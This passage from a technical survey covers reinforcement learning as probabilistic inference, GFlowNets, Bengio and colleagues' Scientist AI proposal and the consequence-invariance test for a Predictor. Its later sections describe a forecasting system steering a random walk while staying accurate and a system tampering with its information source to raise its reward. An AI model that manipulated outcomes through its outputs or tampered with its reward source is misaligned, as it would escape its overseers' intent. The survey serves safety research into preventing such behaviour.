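
Arriojas, Adamczyk and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian inference approach for entropy regularized reinforcement learning with stochastic dynamics*, look for a Bayesian derivation to replace this constrained optimization. The example shows that exact conditioning can produce cautious actions if the reward changes. An extra penalty of 6.7 points for taking the risky action would reduce its probability to 0.03%, although its posterior chance of success would still be 99.96%. This penalty equals the gap between the gamble's two Q-values, −2.3 and −9, so calculating it requires the fixed-dynamics answer.

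Both methods choose actions according to the probabilities of their outcomes. If the gamble succeeded 95% of the time instead of 10%, exact conditioning would pick it 72% of the time and the fixed-dynamics policy 62%. Removing the false optimism therefore does not make the target independent of consequences.

### What the proof in *Agentic Monte Carlo* assumes

In *Agentic Monte Carlo*, Hwang and colleagues apply the equivalence to language-model agents that shop online, run simulated science experiments and craft items in a game. They fold the environment's transition probabilities into the policy and leave actions out of the notation. They then derive the best distribution over whole trajectories, as if training could adjust every part of a trajectory, including the environment's responses.

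This makes no difference in a deterministic environment, but Hwang and colleagues allow for tools that respond at random. Their posterior is then too optimistic about the tools' responses, and training the language model alone could not make it match that posterior.

Their own method doesn't change the language model. It runs several trajectories in parallel, drops unpromising ones, copies promising ones and can return the best at the end. This gives some control over luck when an environment can be run many times without consequence. Someone who tries the risky action 50 times in a simulator has a better than 99% chance of at least one success. The optimistic posterior is then justified because failed runs can be discarded, but a delivery van stuck in a traffic jam can't start its trip again.

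### Planning as a separate kind of inference

In *What type of inference is planning?*, Lázaro-Gredilla, Ku and colleagues (2024) observe that researchers use the term "planning as inference" for several different calculations. One finds the single trajectory with the highest product of probability and exponentiated reward. Another, marginal inference, sums this product over all trajectories. A third, marginal MAP, finds the best fixed list of actions while averaging over what the environment might do.

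When outcomes depend on chance, none of these is quite planning, because a planner can see what happens before choosing the next action. Suppose a bridge is open half the time and the alternative is a long detour. A policy can specify the bridge if it is open and the detour if it is closed, whereas a fixed list of actions specifies one route in advance. In a deterministic environment, the outcomes can be predicted from the start, so the best fixed list does as well as the best policy.

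Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues prove that all these types of inference maximize the same main term plus different entropy terms. Planning includes the entropy of the environment's transitions but not that of the actions. They tested the effect of this difference on 5,000 small, randomly generated decision problems. Where outcomes were highly random, their approximate planning method beat even exact versions of the other types of inference. Where outcomes were nearly certain, exact search for the best trajectory or the best action list did better than their approximation. In another test, an agent could give up some reward to reduce how much it needed to react to its environment. Their method chose not to and earned a reward of 1, while a strong marginal-MAP planner did and earned 0.33.

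Their version of planning does not by itself remove optimism. It maximizes (1/λ) log E[exp(λR)], where R is the total reward and λ is a risk parameter. This objective approaches ordinary expected reward as λ approaches zero, but it favors risk at any positive λ. In the example with the safe and risky actions, the gamble scores higher once λ exceeds about 2.3.

Tolpin (2026), in *MDP Planning as Policy Inference*, avoids the optimism by defining the posterior over policies instead of trajectories. Each deterministic policy, which always takes the same action in a given state, gets a weight of exp(J), where J is its expected total reward. Tolpin thus averages over chance before exponentiating. For the two actions in the example, the weights are e⁻¹ and e⁻⁹, so the risky policy again has a probability of 0.03%.

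In a one-step choice like this, Tolpin's posterior always agrees with maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, but over several steps the two can differ. In one of his examples, an agent can stop and receive a reward of 1, or wait and receive nothing. Waiting returns the agent to the same choice half the time and otherwise ends the episode. The posterior over policies assigns 73% probability to stopping, while the maximum-entropy policy stops with probability 55% on each visit. The maximum-entropy objective adds an entropy bonus every time the agent makes the choice, so returning to it has some value. A policy drawn from Tolpin's posterior takes the same action on every visit, so returning adds no value.

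The approximation method can still reintroduce optimism. Tolpin estimates his posterior by simulating ten candidate policies at once and copying those that do well. If each simulation has its own random events, a policy can be copied because it was lucky rather than good. So when candidates take the same action on the same visit to a state, he gives them the same result. On a slippery grid with a swamp beside the starting square, the agent mostly moved away from the swamp when candidates shared random events this way. When they didn't, it often took the shortest path to the goal and risked slipping into the swamp.

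### Imitating the attempts that succeeded

A simpler way to use a posterior is to collect many attempts, keep the successful ones and train a model to imitate the actions in them. Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, notes that developers do this when they fine-tune language models on their own correct answers. If π₀ is the policy that produced the attempts, the target is

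π₊(a | s) = π₀(a | s) × P(success | s, a) / P(success | s).

This is an exact posterior over actions. But attempts succeed through luck as well as good choices, and a policy that imitates the successful ones can reproduce only the choices.

Even so, Russo proves that exact success conditioning never lowers the success rate. The target π₊ maximizes an estimate of the improvement in success rate, subject to a limit on how far the policy moves from π₀. The estimate assumes that the new policy will visit the same states as the old one. The limit uses the chi-squared divergence,

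χ²(π‖π₀) = Σ π₀(a) × ( π(a)/π₀(a) − 1 )²,

averaged over states according to how often successful attempts visit them. This measure heavily penalizes moving probability to actions that π₀ rarely took.

The data determine the size of the limit through a quantity that Russo calls *action-influence*. A state's action-influence is the variance of the success probabilities across actions, divided by the square of their mean. Russo proves that in every state it equals both the chi-squared change in the policy and the estimated relative improvement.

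The safe and risky actions illustrate this if we convert rewards into success probabilities, with a reward of −10 becoming a probability of 0 and a reward of 0 becoming a probability of 1. The safe action then succeeds 90% of the time and the risky one 10%. Starting from an even split, success conditioning picks the safe action 90% of the time, which raises the success rate from 50% to 82%. The relative improvement, the chi-squared change and the action-influence are all 0.64.

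The improvement from success conditioning can also be very small. In Russo's example, two actions succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time. If a policy initially chooses each action equally often, conditioning on success raises its success rate from 50% to 50.005%, while always choosing the better action would raise it to 50.5%.

The guarantee applies to whatever the developer defines as success. Suppose a developer keeps only attempts with a total reward above −1. The safe action can never exceed that threshold, so the new policy always gambles, and its expected reward falls from −5 to −9. Russo finds that moderately high thresholds can speed up improvement by separating good actions from mediocre ones, but that very high thresholds select actions with volatile results.

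Levine's exact posterior fits the same pattern if "success" is a random label that each trajectory receives with probability exp(R/β). Copying the posterior's actions then raises the probability of the label but doesn't necessarily raise expected reward. If the policy initially splits evenly between the safe and risky actions, copying raises expected reward from −5 to −2.7 at β = 1 but lowers it to about −9 at β = 0.1.

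Russo also connects success conditioning with REINFORCE, a standard algorithm for maximizing expected reward. If developers collect new attempts after every small training step, the two methods' updates point in the same direction. A series of small Bayesian updates on success can therefore be a way to maximize expected reward.

### Not knowing how the environment works

The examples so far assume that the agent knows the odds, but in most reinforcement learning it has to discover them. O'Donoghue, Osband and Ionescu argue in *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* (2020) that control as inference ignores uncertainty about the odds. Its "posterior" over actions comes from exponentiated estimates of reward, and generally differs from the probability, given the data so far, that each action is best.

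In their example, an agent chooses repeatedly among N actions. The first always gives a reward of 1. The second gives either +2 every time or −2 every time, and the agent does not know which. The rest give slightly less than 1. The agent can find out what the second action gives by trying it once. If it gives +2, the agent should keep taking it, and if it gives −2, the agent has lost 3 points compared with the first action and can avoid the second from then on. With even odds, the expected loss from this strategy is 1.5 points.

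Soft Q-learning, an algorithm based on control as inference, uses only the second action's average reward, which is zero. With ten actions, it tries that action about 4% of the time when β = 1 and 0.07% when β = 0.2. O'Donoghue and colleagues show that soft Q-learning's total loss grows at least in proportion to the number of actions. Thompson sampling draws one possible environment from the posterior given the data and takes the best action for that environment. Its expected loss in this problem is 2 points, however many actions there are.

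They fix the framework with K-learning, an algorithm that averages the exponentiated value of an action over the agent's uncertainty about that value. At β = 1, the second action's weight becomes 3.76, the average of e² and e⁻², instead of e⁰ = 1. With ten actions, K-learning tries this action 13% of the time at β = 1 and 89% of the time at β = 0.2.

Averaging exponentials also made exact conditioning too optimistic about the gamble. It is useful here because the unknown is a fixed fact that one trial reveals. When a gamble's odds are known, a failure doesn't change the odds of the next one, so the agent learns nothing by being optimistic about it.

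The difference matters more when a reward lies many steps away. In DeepSea, a test on a square grid, the agent must move right at every step to reach the only large reward, and each move right carries a small penalty. Random moves would succeed about once in a million attempts on a 20-by-20 grid. O'Donoghue and colleagues found that K-learning and Thompson sampling still performed well as the grid grew, while soft Q-learning did not. They add that algorithms based on control as inference can perform extremely well where exploration is not the main difficulty.

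Tarbouriech, Lattimore and O'Donoghue (2023) developed the repair further in *Probabilistic Inference in Reinforcement Learning Done Right*. They analyze the posterior probability that each state and action is part of optimal behavior, given what the agent has learned about its environment. The standard framework instead treats the optimality variables as observed, with probabilities set by exponentiated reward. They prove that sampling actions from the posterior probabilities limits the expected total loss from learning. Since the exact probabilities require too much computation, they approximate them by solving a tractable optimization problem, and prove a similar limit for the resulting method, VAPOR.

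These probabilities are an ordinary posterior, because they are conditioned on observations rather than on an invented "yes". An agent that acts on them is still pursuing reward, because they are estimates of which actions lead to the most reward.

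## How do generative flow networks sample in proportion to reward?

A generative flow network, or GFlowNet, is a model that builds objects step by step. It is trained to produce each finished object with probability proportional to its reward, so an object with twice the reward should appear twice as often. Emmanuel Bengio and colleagues introduced GFlowNets in 2021 to propose varied candidate molecules, and other researchers have since used them to sample from Bayesian posteriors. Each step usually has a predictable result, so the lucky gambles that complicate control as inference do not arise. But there may be many ways to build the same object, which creates a different problem.

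The reward in a GFlowNet, written R(x), is a non-negative score that corresponds to the exponentiated reward of the earlier sections, not to the reward r(x) itself. For example, setting R(x) = π₀(x) exp(r(x)/β) makes the reward-tilted posterior the target.

### Flow through a graph of unfinished objects

*Generative Flow Networks as Entropy-Regularized RL* (Tiapkin, Naumov and colleagues, 2023) describes building an object as moving through a *directed acyclic graph*, a network of one-way steps without loops. Each state is a finished or unfinished object, and each step adds a component. Construction starts from a single empty state, s₀, and ends at a terminal state, x, which is a finished object.

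Suppose a construction kit can produce only two objects, A with a reward of 3 and B with a reward of 1. The builder starts with one of four pieces and then completes the object. One starting piece leads only to A, and the other three lead only to B, so A has one building path and B has three. The rewards add up to 4, so A should appear 75% of the time and B 25%.

The word "flow" comes from a comparison with liquid. Suppose 4 liters enter the graph at the empty state, and 3 liters reach A and 1 liter reaches B. No liquid is added or lost on the way, so the amount entering each intermediate state equals the amount leaving it. *Towards Understanding the Training of GFlowNets* (2026) gives the two conditions for proportional sampling: intermediate states conserve flow, and the flow into each finished object equals its reward. A builder who picks each step in proportion to its flow will then produce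 each object in proportion to its reward.

Let F(s) be the flow through state s, and F(s→s′) the flow along the step from s to s′. Two policies follow from these quantities. The *forward policy* builds objects:

P_F(s′ | s) = F(s→s′) / F(s)

The *backward policy* takes them apart, by giving a probability to each state that could have come just before s′:

P_B(s | s′) = F(s→s′) / F(s′)

If B's liter divides evenly among its three paths, each path carries a third of a liter. The forward policy then picks A's first piece with probability 3/4 and each of B's three first pieces with probability 1/12. The backward probability from B to each of its first pieces is 1/3. The backward probability from A is 1 because only one path leads to it.

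### The trajectory balance condition

Checking the flow at every state is impractical in a large graph. Malkin and colleagues therefore proposed a condition in 2022 that applies to whole trajectories and needs only the two policies, the reward and one constant. For every complete trajectory s₀, s₁, …, sₙ, where sₙ is the finished object x, *trajectory balance* requires

Z × P_F(s₁ | s₀) × … × P_F(sₙ | sₙ₋₁) = R(x) × P_B(s₀ | s₁) × … × P_B(sₙ₋₁ | sₙ).

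Z is the sum of the rewards of all finished objects, which is also the flow out of the empty state. The left side is the flow that the forward policy sends along this trajectory, and the right side is the part of x's reward that the backward policy assigns to the trajectory. On one of B's paths in the construction kit, the left side is 4 × 1/12 × 1 and the right side is 1 × 1/3 × 1, and both equal 1/3.

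Summing both sides of the condition over all trajectories that end at x shows why it gives the right probabilities. The left side becomes Z times P(x), the probability that the forward policy produces x. The right side becomes R(x), because the products of backward probabilities add up to 1, since taking x apart always follows exactly one of these trajectories back to the empty state. So Z × P(x) = R(x), and P(x) = R(x)/Z.

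The argument works for any backward policy. If half of B's flow takes one path and a quarter takes each of the others, the forward policy must pick B's first pieces with probabilities 1/8, 1/16 and 1/16, which still add up to 1/4. Gritsaev, Morozov and colleagues (2024) note in *Optimizing Backward Policies in GFlowNets via Trajectory Likelihood Maximization* that each fixed backward policy has exactly one matching forward policy. The choice of backward policy therefore affects how objects are built but not the distribution of finished objects.

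Training minimizes the square of the logarithm of the ratio of the condition's two sides. A neural network supplies the forward policy and sometimes the backward one, and Z is a separate learned parameter. If the loss is zero on every trajectory, sampling is exactly proportional to reward. Other versions of the loss compare shorter stretches of a trajectory. *Detailed balance*, for example, requires F(s) P_F(s′ | s) = F(s′) P_B(s | s′) at each step.

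The trajectories used in training do not have to come from the current forward policy, as long as every trajectory has some chance of appearing. This lets developers explore widely or reuse old data.

In *GFlowNet Foundations*, Bengio, Lahlou and colleagues (2021) contrast GFlowNets with Markov chain Monte Carlo, a family of methods that also needs only an unnormalized score. Those methods move from one finished object to another by small random changes, and they can take extremely long to cross a low-scoring region between two high-scoring ones. A trained GFlowNet builds each sample from scratch, so it has no such region to cross. However, training requires a lot of computation up front, and the method helps only if the high-scoring objects share patterns from which a network can generalize.

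### Why ordinary entropy bonuses count paths

When each action has only one possible result, maximum-entropy reinforcement learning makes each trajectory's probability proportional to the exponential of its total reward. It therefore seems that a developer could obtain a GFlowNet by giving a reward of log R(x) for each finished object x and zero reward for the intermediate steps.

In the construction kit, this gives A's only path a weight of 3 and each of B's three paths a weight of 1. A and B then appear equally often, although A's reward is three times as large. In general, the probability of an object x is proportional to n(x)R(x), where n(x) is the number of paths that lead to x. The entropy bonus encourages variety in the paths the policy takes, but the developer wanted variety only in the objects it builds.

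| Training objective | Weight of A's path | Weight of each path to B | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected reward alone | — | — | 100% | 0% |
| Entropy bonus, final reward only | 3 | 1 | 50% | 50% |
| GFlowNet | 3 | 1/3 | 75% | 25% |

The bias grows quickly with the size of the object. If a model builds a diagram by adding arrows in any order, a diagram with 3 arrows can be built along 6 paths, and one with 10 arrows along more than 3.6 million. Text written from left to right avoids this bias because the graph is a tree, with only one path to each text. The bias therefore does not affect the results for language models in the earlier sections.

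Tiapkin and colleagues proved that, on any directed acyclic graph, a GFlowNet's forward policy is exactly the optimal policy of a maximum-entropy reinforcement learning problem. They fix a backward policy, give a reward of log P_B(s | s′) for each building step and log R(x) at the end, and add an entropy bonus of weight 1. The equivalence therefore holds more widely than Bengio and colleagues concluded in *GFlowNet Foundations*, which limited it to trees.

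In the kit, each path to B now carries a penalty of log(1/3), or about −1.10, which reduces its weight from 1 to 1/3. The three paths together have a weight of 1, while A has a weight of 3. Any fixed backward policy removes the bias, because it divides one unit of probability among the paths to each object. The correction is easy to see with the policy P_B(s | s′) = n(s)/n(s′), which Mohammadpour and colleagues studied. The factors along a path cancel except for 1/n(x), so each path's weight is divided by the number of paths to x.

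The same paper also proves a counterpart to the identity for KL-regularized fine-tuning. A policy's expected reward plus entropy equals log Z minus the reverse KL divergence from its trajectory distribution to the target's. In the example, the GFlowNet policy scores log 4, or 1.39, the policy that splits evenly between A and B scores 1.24, and one that always builds A scores 1.10. The divergence between the distributions of finished objects is never larger than the divergence between the trajectory distributions, so a policy with nearly the best score also samples objects in nearly the right proportions.

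Halving the weight on the entropy bonus from 1 to 0.5 squares the backward probabilities as well as the rewards, so A gets 96% of the probability. Squaring only the rewards would give A the intended 90%. To get that result, developers also have to halve the step rewards.

The equivalence also depends on keeping the backward policy fixed, because changing it changes the rewards. Standard GFlowNet methods often train both policies together, which can speed up learning. Gritsaev and colleagues adapt this to reinforcement learning by alternating two updates. The first raises the probability that the backward policy assigns to trajectories the forward policy just produced, and the second improves the forward policy under the resulting rewards. They report faster convergence in complex environments.

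### The correction in recent training methods

The researchers who introduced GFlowNets also tried proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm now common in language-model training, and it tended to converge on one kind of molecule. Zykova-Myzina, Gritsaev and colleagues (2026), in *Proximal Policy Optimization for Amortized Discrete Sampling*, attribute this to leaving out the step rewards and the entropy bonus. Without them, the optimum is to build the highest-reward object every time. Tiapkin and colleagues instead say the original experiment had an entropy bonus, but at less than full weight. On either account, PPO was not being trained to sample in proportion to reward.

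Zykova-Myzina and colleagues supply both missing parts. Their version of PPO learned faster than naive PPO and the established GFlowNet losses on a range of tests, including generating molecular graphs.

They also explain why it matters whether the reward contains the policy being trained. An earlier method by Niu and colleagues put the forward policy's log-probabilities into the reward, which therefore changed with every update. Korbak had noted the same feature in language model training when developers add a KL penalty to the reward. PPO makes several updates on each batch of trajectories, usually reusing estimates from the start of the batch. If the reward contains the policy, this reuse silently drops part of the entropy term. Tiapkin's step rewards contain only the fixed backward policy, so they stay the same while the forward policy changes.

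*Evaluating GFlowNet from partial episodes for stable and flexible policy-based training* (2026) uses balance conditions on parts of a trajectory to train the value estimates that policy-based algorithms rely on.

### When steps have uncertain results

All of this assumes that the chosen step determines the next state. The previous section's gamble breaks this assumption because it succeeds only 10% of the time. Under any policy that ever takes the gamble, failures are nine times as common as successes, so if R scores the two equally, no policy can sample in proportion to R. *GFlowNet Foundations* proves that such a policy may not exist when chance affects the next state, using a simpler case in which an outcome has a positive reward but the environment never produces it.

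*Stochastic Generative Flow Networks* (2023) extends the method to environments with random transitions, still aiming to sample in proportion to R. A policy that satisfies the extended balance conditions does sample in this proportion, but *Expected flow networks in stochastic environments and two-player zero-sum games* (2023) points out that in some environments no policy can satisfy them. It proposes more general conditions to avoid this problem.

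Exact conditioning dealt with the same obstacle by raising the probability of lucky outcomes above its true value. Balance conditions that contain the environment's real probabilities prevent this, so the mismatch keeps the loss from reaching zero.

### When R scores a molecule

In the standard molecule task, the model generates compounds meant to bind to a protein called soluble epoxide hydrolase. It starts with nothing and joins building blocks from a fixed list. There are about 10¹⁶ possible states, each with 100 to 2,000 possible next steps. A neural network scores each molecule by predicting the result of a docking calculation, which estimates how well the molecule fits the protein.

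Developers then raise this score to a power, and Tiapkin and colleagues tested powers from 4 to 16. At a power of 4, a molecule with twice the predicted score is 16 times as probable, and at a power of 10 it is 1,024 times as probable. A high power has the same effect as a low temperature and moves the sampler closer to a maximizer. In these tests, a reinforcement learning algorithm with the corrected rewards matched the target better than trajectory balance or detailed balance. It also found more distinct groups of high-scoring molecules than any of the GFlowNet losses tested.

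Sampling in proportion to reward is useful here because the scorer can be wrong. A maximizer would propose molecules only from the family the scorer rates highest, even if that rating is an error. A GFlowNet also proposes molecules from other high-scoring families, so one error affects only part of the batch.

*GFlowNet Foundations* describes a loop in which researchers use the two models to choose molecules for expensive laboratory tests. The GFlowNet proposes a varied batch of molecules, the laboratory tests them, and the scorer trains on the results. The GFlowNet then trains on the updated scorer. Researchers can also add a bonus for molecules about which the scorer is uncertain, so that the next tests improve the scorer more. The laboratory results therefore help determine R in the next round.

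### When R is prior times likelihood

To sample from a posterior, a developer sets R equal to the prior probability of a hypothesis times the likelihood of the data under it. Z is then the overall probability of the data, so R/Z is the hypothesis's posterior probability by Bayes' rule.

*Bayesian Structure Learning with Generative Flow Networks* (Deleu, Góis and colleagues, 2022) applies these networks to diagrams whose arrows show how variables depend on one another. Such diagrams can sometimes be read as showing causes and effects. For a diagram G and a fixed dataset D, the reward is R(G) = P(D | G) × P(G). The model starts with no arrows, adds them one at a time and may stop at any point. In the thesis *Generative Flow Networks* (2025), Deleu calls this application an ideal fit because a diagram is a discrete object that breaks up naturally into arrows.

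Suppose a survey records how much people exercise and how well they sleep. The three possible diagrams are no link, exercise affecting sleep, and sleep affecting exercise, with prior probabilities of 50%, 25% and 25%. Survey data often can't show the direction of an effect, so suppose the data are eight times as probable under either direction as under no link. Multiplying prior by likelihood gives rewards in the ratio 0.5 to 2 to 2, and so posterior probabilities of 11%, 44% and 44%. A reward maximizer could return only one of the two directions, whereas a GFlowNet should produce both equally often.

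The number of possible diagrams without loops grows from 543 for four variables to more than 4 × 10¹⁸ for ten, which is too many to list. So Deleu and colleagues could compute the exact posterior only in small cases, where they found that the GFlowNet approximated it accurately.

Their loss relies on every partial diagram also being a complete one, which means the model can stop at any state s. The flow through s must therefore equal R(s) divided by the probability of stopping there. When this is substituted into detailed balance, the reward appears only as the ratio R(s′)/R(s), the factor by which adding one arrow changes the prior times the likelihood, so the model does not need to estimate Z or any other flow.

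Path counting would be especially harmful here. A diagram with four arrows can be built along 24 paths, and one with three arrows along 6. Reinforcement learning with an entropy bonus and no correction for the number of paths would multiply the odds of a four-arrow diagram over a three-arrow one by four, although nothing in the data supports this increase.

The same idea applies to hidden explanations of text. Suppose a story begins "The picnic started at noon" and ends "They all ran indoors", with the sentence between them missing. A language model can continue the beginning, but it cannot directly sample a middle that also fits the ending. The prior of a candidate sentence is its probability given the beginning, and the likelihood is the probability of the ending given both. If "It started to rain" has a prior of 1% and a likelihood of 30%, while "They ate sandwiches" has a prior of 5%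 and a likelihood of 0.2%, the first should appear 30 times as often. Hu and colleagues fine-tuned language models with a GFlowNet objective to do this kind of inference. *Flow of Spans* (2026) describes this as amortizing, meaning that most of the computation for each posterior is done during training.

Nothing in trajectory balance depends on what R measures, so one training algorithm can serve both molecule design and causal inference:

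| | Molecule design | Causal diagrams |
|---|---|---|
| One building step | Attach a block | Add an arrow |
| R | Predicted binding, raised to a power | Prior × likelihood of fixed data |
| What makes R high | The molecule would do what developers want | The diagram is plausible and fits the data |
| What happens to R after sampling | Laboratory results can change it | It stays fixed unless someone adds data |

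A trained GFlowNet can also be a starting point for maximizing reward. Bengio and colleagues prove in *GFlowNet Foundations* that always taking the step with the highest expected reward never lowers the expected reward. In the construction kit, this would mean always building A, which would raise the average reward from 2.5 to 3.

### Internal and external actions

*GFlowNet Foundations* distinguishes actions within a computation from actions on the world. Reinforcement learning grew out of the study of agents acting in an external environment they do not fully know. GFlowNets came from a setting where the effect of each action is known, because the action only changes an unfinished object in the computer's memory. Bengio and colleagues describe such steps as the internal actions of a system working something out, and compare them to the use of attention in neural networks. External actions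 can have unpredictable results, so GFlowNets had to be extended to stochastic environments to handle them.

This distinction explains why the mathematics is exact in one setting and may fail in the other. Molecule design and causal inference differ in R, not in whether their actions are internal, because attaching a block to a molecule in memory is as internal as adding an arrow to a causal graph. Bengio and colleagues list a plan among the things that internal actions can construct. If R measured how well each plan would work, the GFlowNet would sample plans with better expected results more often, even though none of its building steps affected the world.

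### The role of GFlowNets in the Scientist AI proposal

In their 2025 proposal for Scientist AI, Bengio and colleagues name GFlowNet objectives among the methods that could approximate a posterior over theories of the world. The reward R would be the prior probability of a theory times the likelihood of the observed data under it. The prior halves with each additional bit in a theory's description, so a theory that is 10 bits longer must make the data 1,024 times as likely to be equally probable overall. A second network would answer questions by approximating the average of the theories' predictions, weighted by posterior probability.

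They prefer this to finding one best theory because averaging guards against overconfidence. In the survey example, suppose someone asks whether making people exercise less would harm their sleep. A system that had kept only the theory that sleep affects exercise would predict no harm. Averaging over the posterior gives a 44% probability that exercise affects sleep, which is enough to justify caution.

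The proposal cites work by Deleu and colleagues as evidence that the method can work. It adds that researchers had so far tried the method only on specialized theories, which were short enough that networks much smaller than the largest AI models could generate them. A GFlowNet can also miss a good theory if no training trajectory has come near it. Bengio and colleagues compare this to looking for mountains with only an altimeter, and suggest giving the system all existing scientific theories as starting points.

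The proposal also includes a GFlowNet that would design experiments, using a different kind of reward. R would increase with an experiment's expected information gain, which is how much its result is expected to reduce uncertainty about which theory is right. For example, assigning people to exercise could settle whether exercise affects sleep or sleep affects exercise, while another survey might do little to settle it, so the trial would have a higher reward.

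To estimate this reward without running every experiment, the system would draw a candidate experiment, a relevant theory from the posterior, and a result that the theory predicts. It would then compare the result's probability under that theory with its probability averaged over all theories. A separate network would learn from many such simulated cases to predict the gain, and its predictions would serve as R. People would carry out or simulate the chosen experiments after a safety check screened out dangerous or unethical ones.

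Here R depends on an experiment's expected consequences, even though all the training takes place in simulation. Bengio and colleagues recognize the risk that a system could raise its apparent information gain by tampering with the source of the information. They propose excluding such tampering from the experiments under consideration and having the system reason about a hypothetical world that its own computations cannot affect.

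## What would make a training target independent of its consequences?

The same GFlowNet algorithm works whether R measures how well a hypothesis fits old data or how useful an experiment would be. So we have to test the target itself to find out whether it favors outputs for their effects. Bengio and colleagues proposed such a test, called consequence-invariance, in their 2026 paper on the Predictor. If an answer changes when we swap futures that the prior treats alike, something other than the evidence favors one of those futures.

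### Relabeling the future

The definition starts from a set of possible worlds, each a complete history, with prior probabilities P₀. Bengio and colleagues divide everything that can differ between worlds into past and future. The past contains the training data D, anything that could have caused them, and the causal laws that might govern the world. The future contains the rest, including the predictions the system will release.

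A *relabeling* σ pairs each world with itself or with another world that has the same past. Every event E must have the same prior probability as the event σE that it turns into, so P₀(σE) = P₀(E).

Suppose tomorrow's weather depends on a ten-sided die, and it rains if the die shows 1 to 7. One relabeling adds 3 to every roll and wraps around after 10, so 2 becomes 5 and 9 becomes 2. "Rain" then becomes "the die shows 4 or more", which also has a probability of 0.7. Swapping rain with dry weather is not a relabeling, because rain has a probability of 0.7 and dry weather has a probability of 0.3.

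In the causal models that Bengio and colleagues use, all randomness comes from independent random bits that work like this die. Any reshuffling of future bits is a relabeling, so there are many relabelings whenever the past does not determine the future.

A relabeling also turns each question into a counterpart. If Q(y | x) is a predictor's probability for y given x, let σQ be the predictor that answers the counterpart question instead, with probability Q(σy | σx). Consequence-invariance then has three versions, each of which must hold for every relabeling:

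| What is invariant | Condition |
|---|---|
| A predictor | Q(σy \| σx) = Q(y \| x) for every question |
| A training objective | J(σQ) = J(Q) for every predictor |
| A training process | An update from σQ to σQ′ is as probable as one from Q to Q′ |

In the die example, an invariant predictor must give "rain" and "4 or more" the same probability, but that probability does not have to be 0.7. A predictor that answers 0.5 to every question is also invariant, so invariance does not guarantee accuracy.

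### Why the posterior is invariant

The posterior probability of y given x is P₀(y | x, D). To prove that it is invariant, we start with the counterpart question and work back to the original:

P₀(σy | σx, D)

= P₀(σy | σx, σD), because D lies in the past, which σ leaves unchanged

= P₀(σy, σx, σD) / P₀(σx, σD), by the definition of conditional probability

= P₀(y, x, D) / P₀(x, D), because σ preserves the prior

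= P₀(y | x, D).

The first step fails if the "data" include something that has not happened yet. If someone conditions on rain tomorrow, "rain" has a probability of 1, but "4 or more" has a probability of only 4/7, because four of the seven rainy rolls are 4 or higher. The result is still a posterior, but it is not invariant. This matters for any posterior whose likelihood rewards future outcomes.

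Bengio and colleagues meet this condition by assumption, considering only causal models in which the Predictor's released answers cannot be causes of its own training data. This is reasonable for a single training run. Later observations added to the dataset for a new run are part of that run's past, even if an earlier Predictor's forecasts helped bring them about. The proof then applies to the new posterior but does not cover effects that build up from one run to the next.

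### Why an invariant target is not enough

A network starts training far from its target and may never reach it exactly. It will almost certainly give different answers to a question and its counterpart at first, and its later errors can be lopsided too. Bengio and colleagues therefore ask that the objective and the updates treat a predictor and its relabeled version alike, rather than expecting every intermediate predictor to be invariant.

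Two objectives with the same target can differ in this respect. Suppose the loss is a weighted sum of squared errors, where P is the posterior and the weights w are positive:

J(Q) = Σ w(x, y) × ( Q(y | x) − P(y | x) )²

The posterior is the only minimum, whatever the weights. If each question has the same weight as its counterpart, relabeling the predictor only reorders the terms of the sum, because the posterior is invariant. So J(σQ) = J(Q). But if "rain" has nine times the weight of "4 or more", the objective is not invariant, and it penalizes errors on "4 or more" less. Bengio and colleagues therefore require each training question to come up as often as its counterpart.

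Their separate ban on rewarding or selecting a predictor for the effects of its answers covers predicted effects as well as observed ones. For example, developers may not use the Predictor's own forecasts of harm to train it to give less harmful answers.

One possible way to make the target independent of its consequences is to split the objective into two parts. The first part trains the Predictor's beliefs about the data, their causes and the laws of nature, and the second trains forecasts that follow from those beliefs. A *stop-gradient*, which treats a quantity as constant during an update, keeps errors in the forecasts from changing the beliefs. Bengio and colleagues have not yet analyzed whether this design meets the formal condition.

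They also argue that an objective that rewards outcomes can't be invariant. Suppose J is a score to maximize, and Q₁ and Q₂ predict equally well, but Q₂ scores higher because releasing it makes a favored outcome more probable. Now let σ swap that outcome with another of equal prior probability. The ranking should reverse, giving J(σQ₂) < J(σQ₁). But if J were invariant, relabeling would not change either score, so J(Q₂) would have to be both higher and lower than J(Q₁).

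The argument works only if some relabeling swaps the two outcomes. Bengio and colleagues present the argument as an informal claim and leave the exact relationship between the ban and formal invariance to future work.

Their main safety theorem gives an upper bound on the probability of training a dangerous predictor, which is the product of two numbers. The first is the largest share of dangerous predictors at any level of loss before training, and the second is the largest factor by which training can increase such a share. Nobody can compute either number in practice, but they offer consequence-invariance as a reason to expect the second to be small.

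### A forecast that steers a random walk

Bengio and colleagues illustrate the definition with a marker that starts at 0 on a number line and moves one step left or right each turn. Before each move, the system releases a forecast q of the chance that the marker will go right, and the forecast influences the move. If q is between 0.25 and 0.75, the true chance of going right is meant to equal q. Otherwise, the true chance is the nearer of those two limits.

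The formula in the paper appears to have its inequality reversed. It moves the marker right when a random number between 0 and 1 is at least q, so a forecast of 0.75 would give only a 25% chance of moving right, and only a forecast of 0.5 would be accurate. The paper states that every forecast from 0.25 to 0.75 is accurate, which requires the marker to move right when the random number is at most q.

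With the corrected rule, a predictor can steer the marker without ever being wrong. Suppose it forecasts 0.75 when the marker is left of +3, 0.25 when it is right of +3, and 0.5 at +3. In the long run, the marker will be at +3 or one step away about 78% of the time.

Consequence-invariance excludes this predictor. Exchanging left and right is a relabeling if it also flips the random bits and turns each forecast of q at position z into a forecast of 1 − q at position −z. An invariant predictor must therefore give "right" at z the same probability as "left" at −z. Let b(z) be the forecast of "right" at z minus one half. The condition is then b(−z) = −b(z):

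| Forecasts | b(−1) | b(0) | b(+1) | Invariant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steer towards +3 | +0.25 | +0.25 | +0.25 | No |
| Always 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| Steer towards 0 | +0.25 | 0 | −0.25 | Yes |
| Push away from 0 | −0.25 | 0 | +0.25 | Yes |

Steering towards 0 passes the test because 0 is its own mirror image. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this gap. In this example, the goal that passes is keeping the marker where it started. If it had started at 5, the relabeling would have to mirror the line around 5 to leave the past unchanged, so steering towards 5 would pass.

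The gap disappears in a second version of the example, where the positions form a ring and a random shift after deployment makes every starting point equally likely. Rotating the ring then only relabels the positions, so an invariant predictor must give the same forecast at every position and cannot keep the marker near any particular one.

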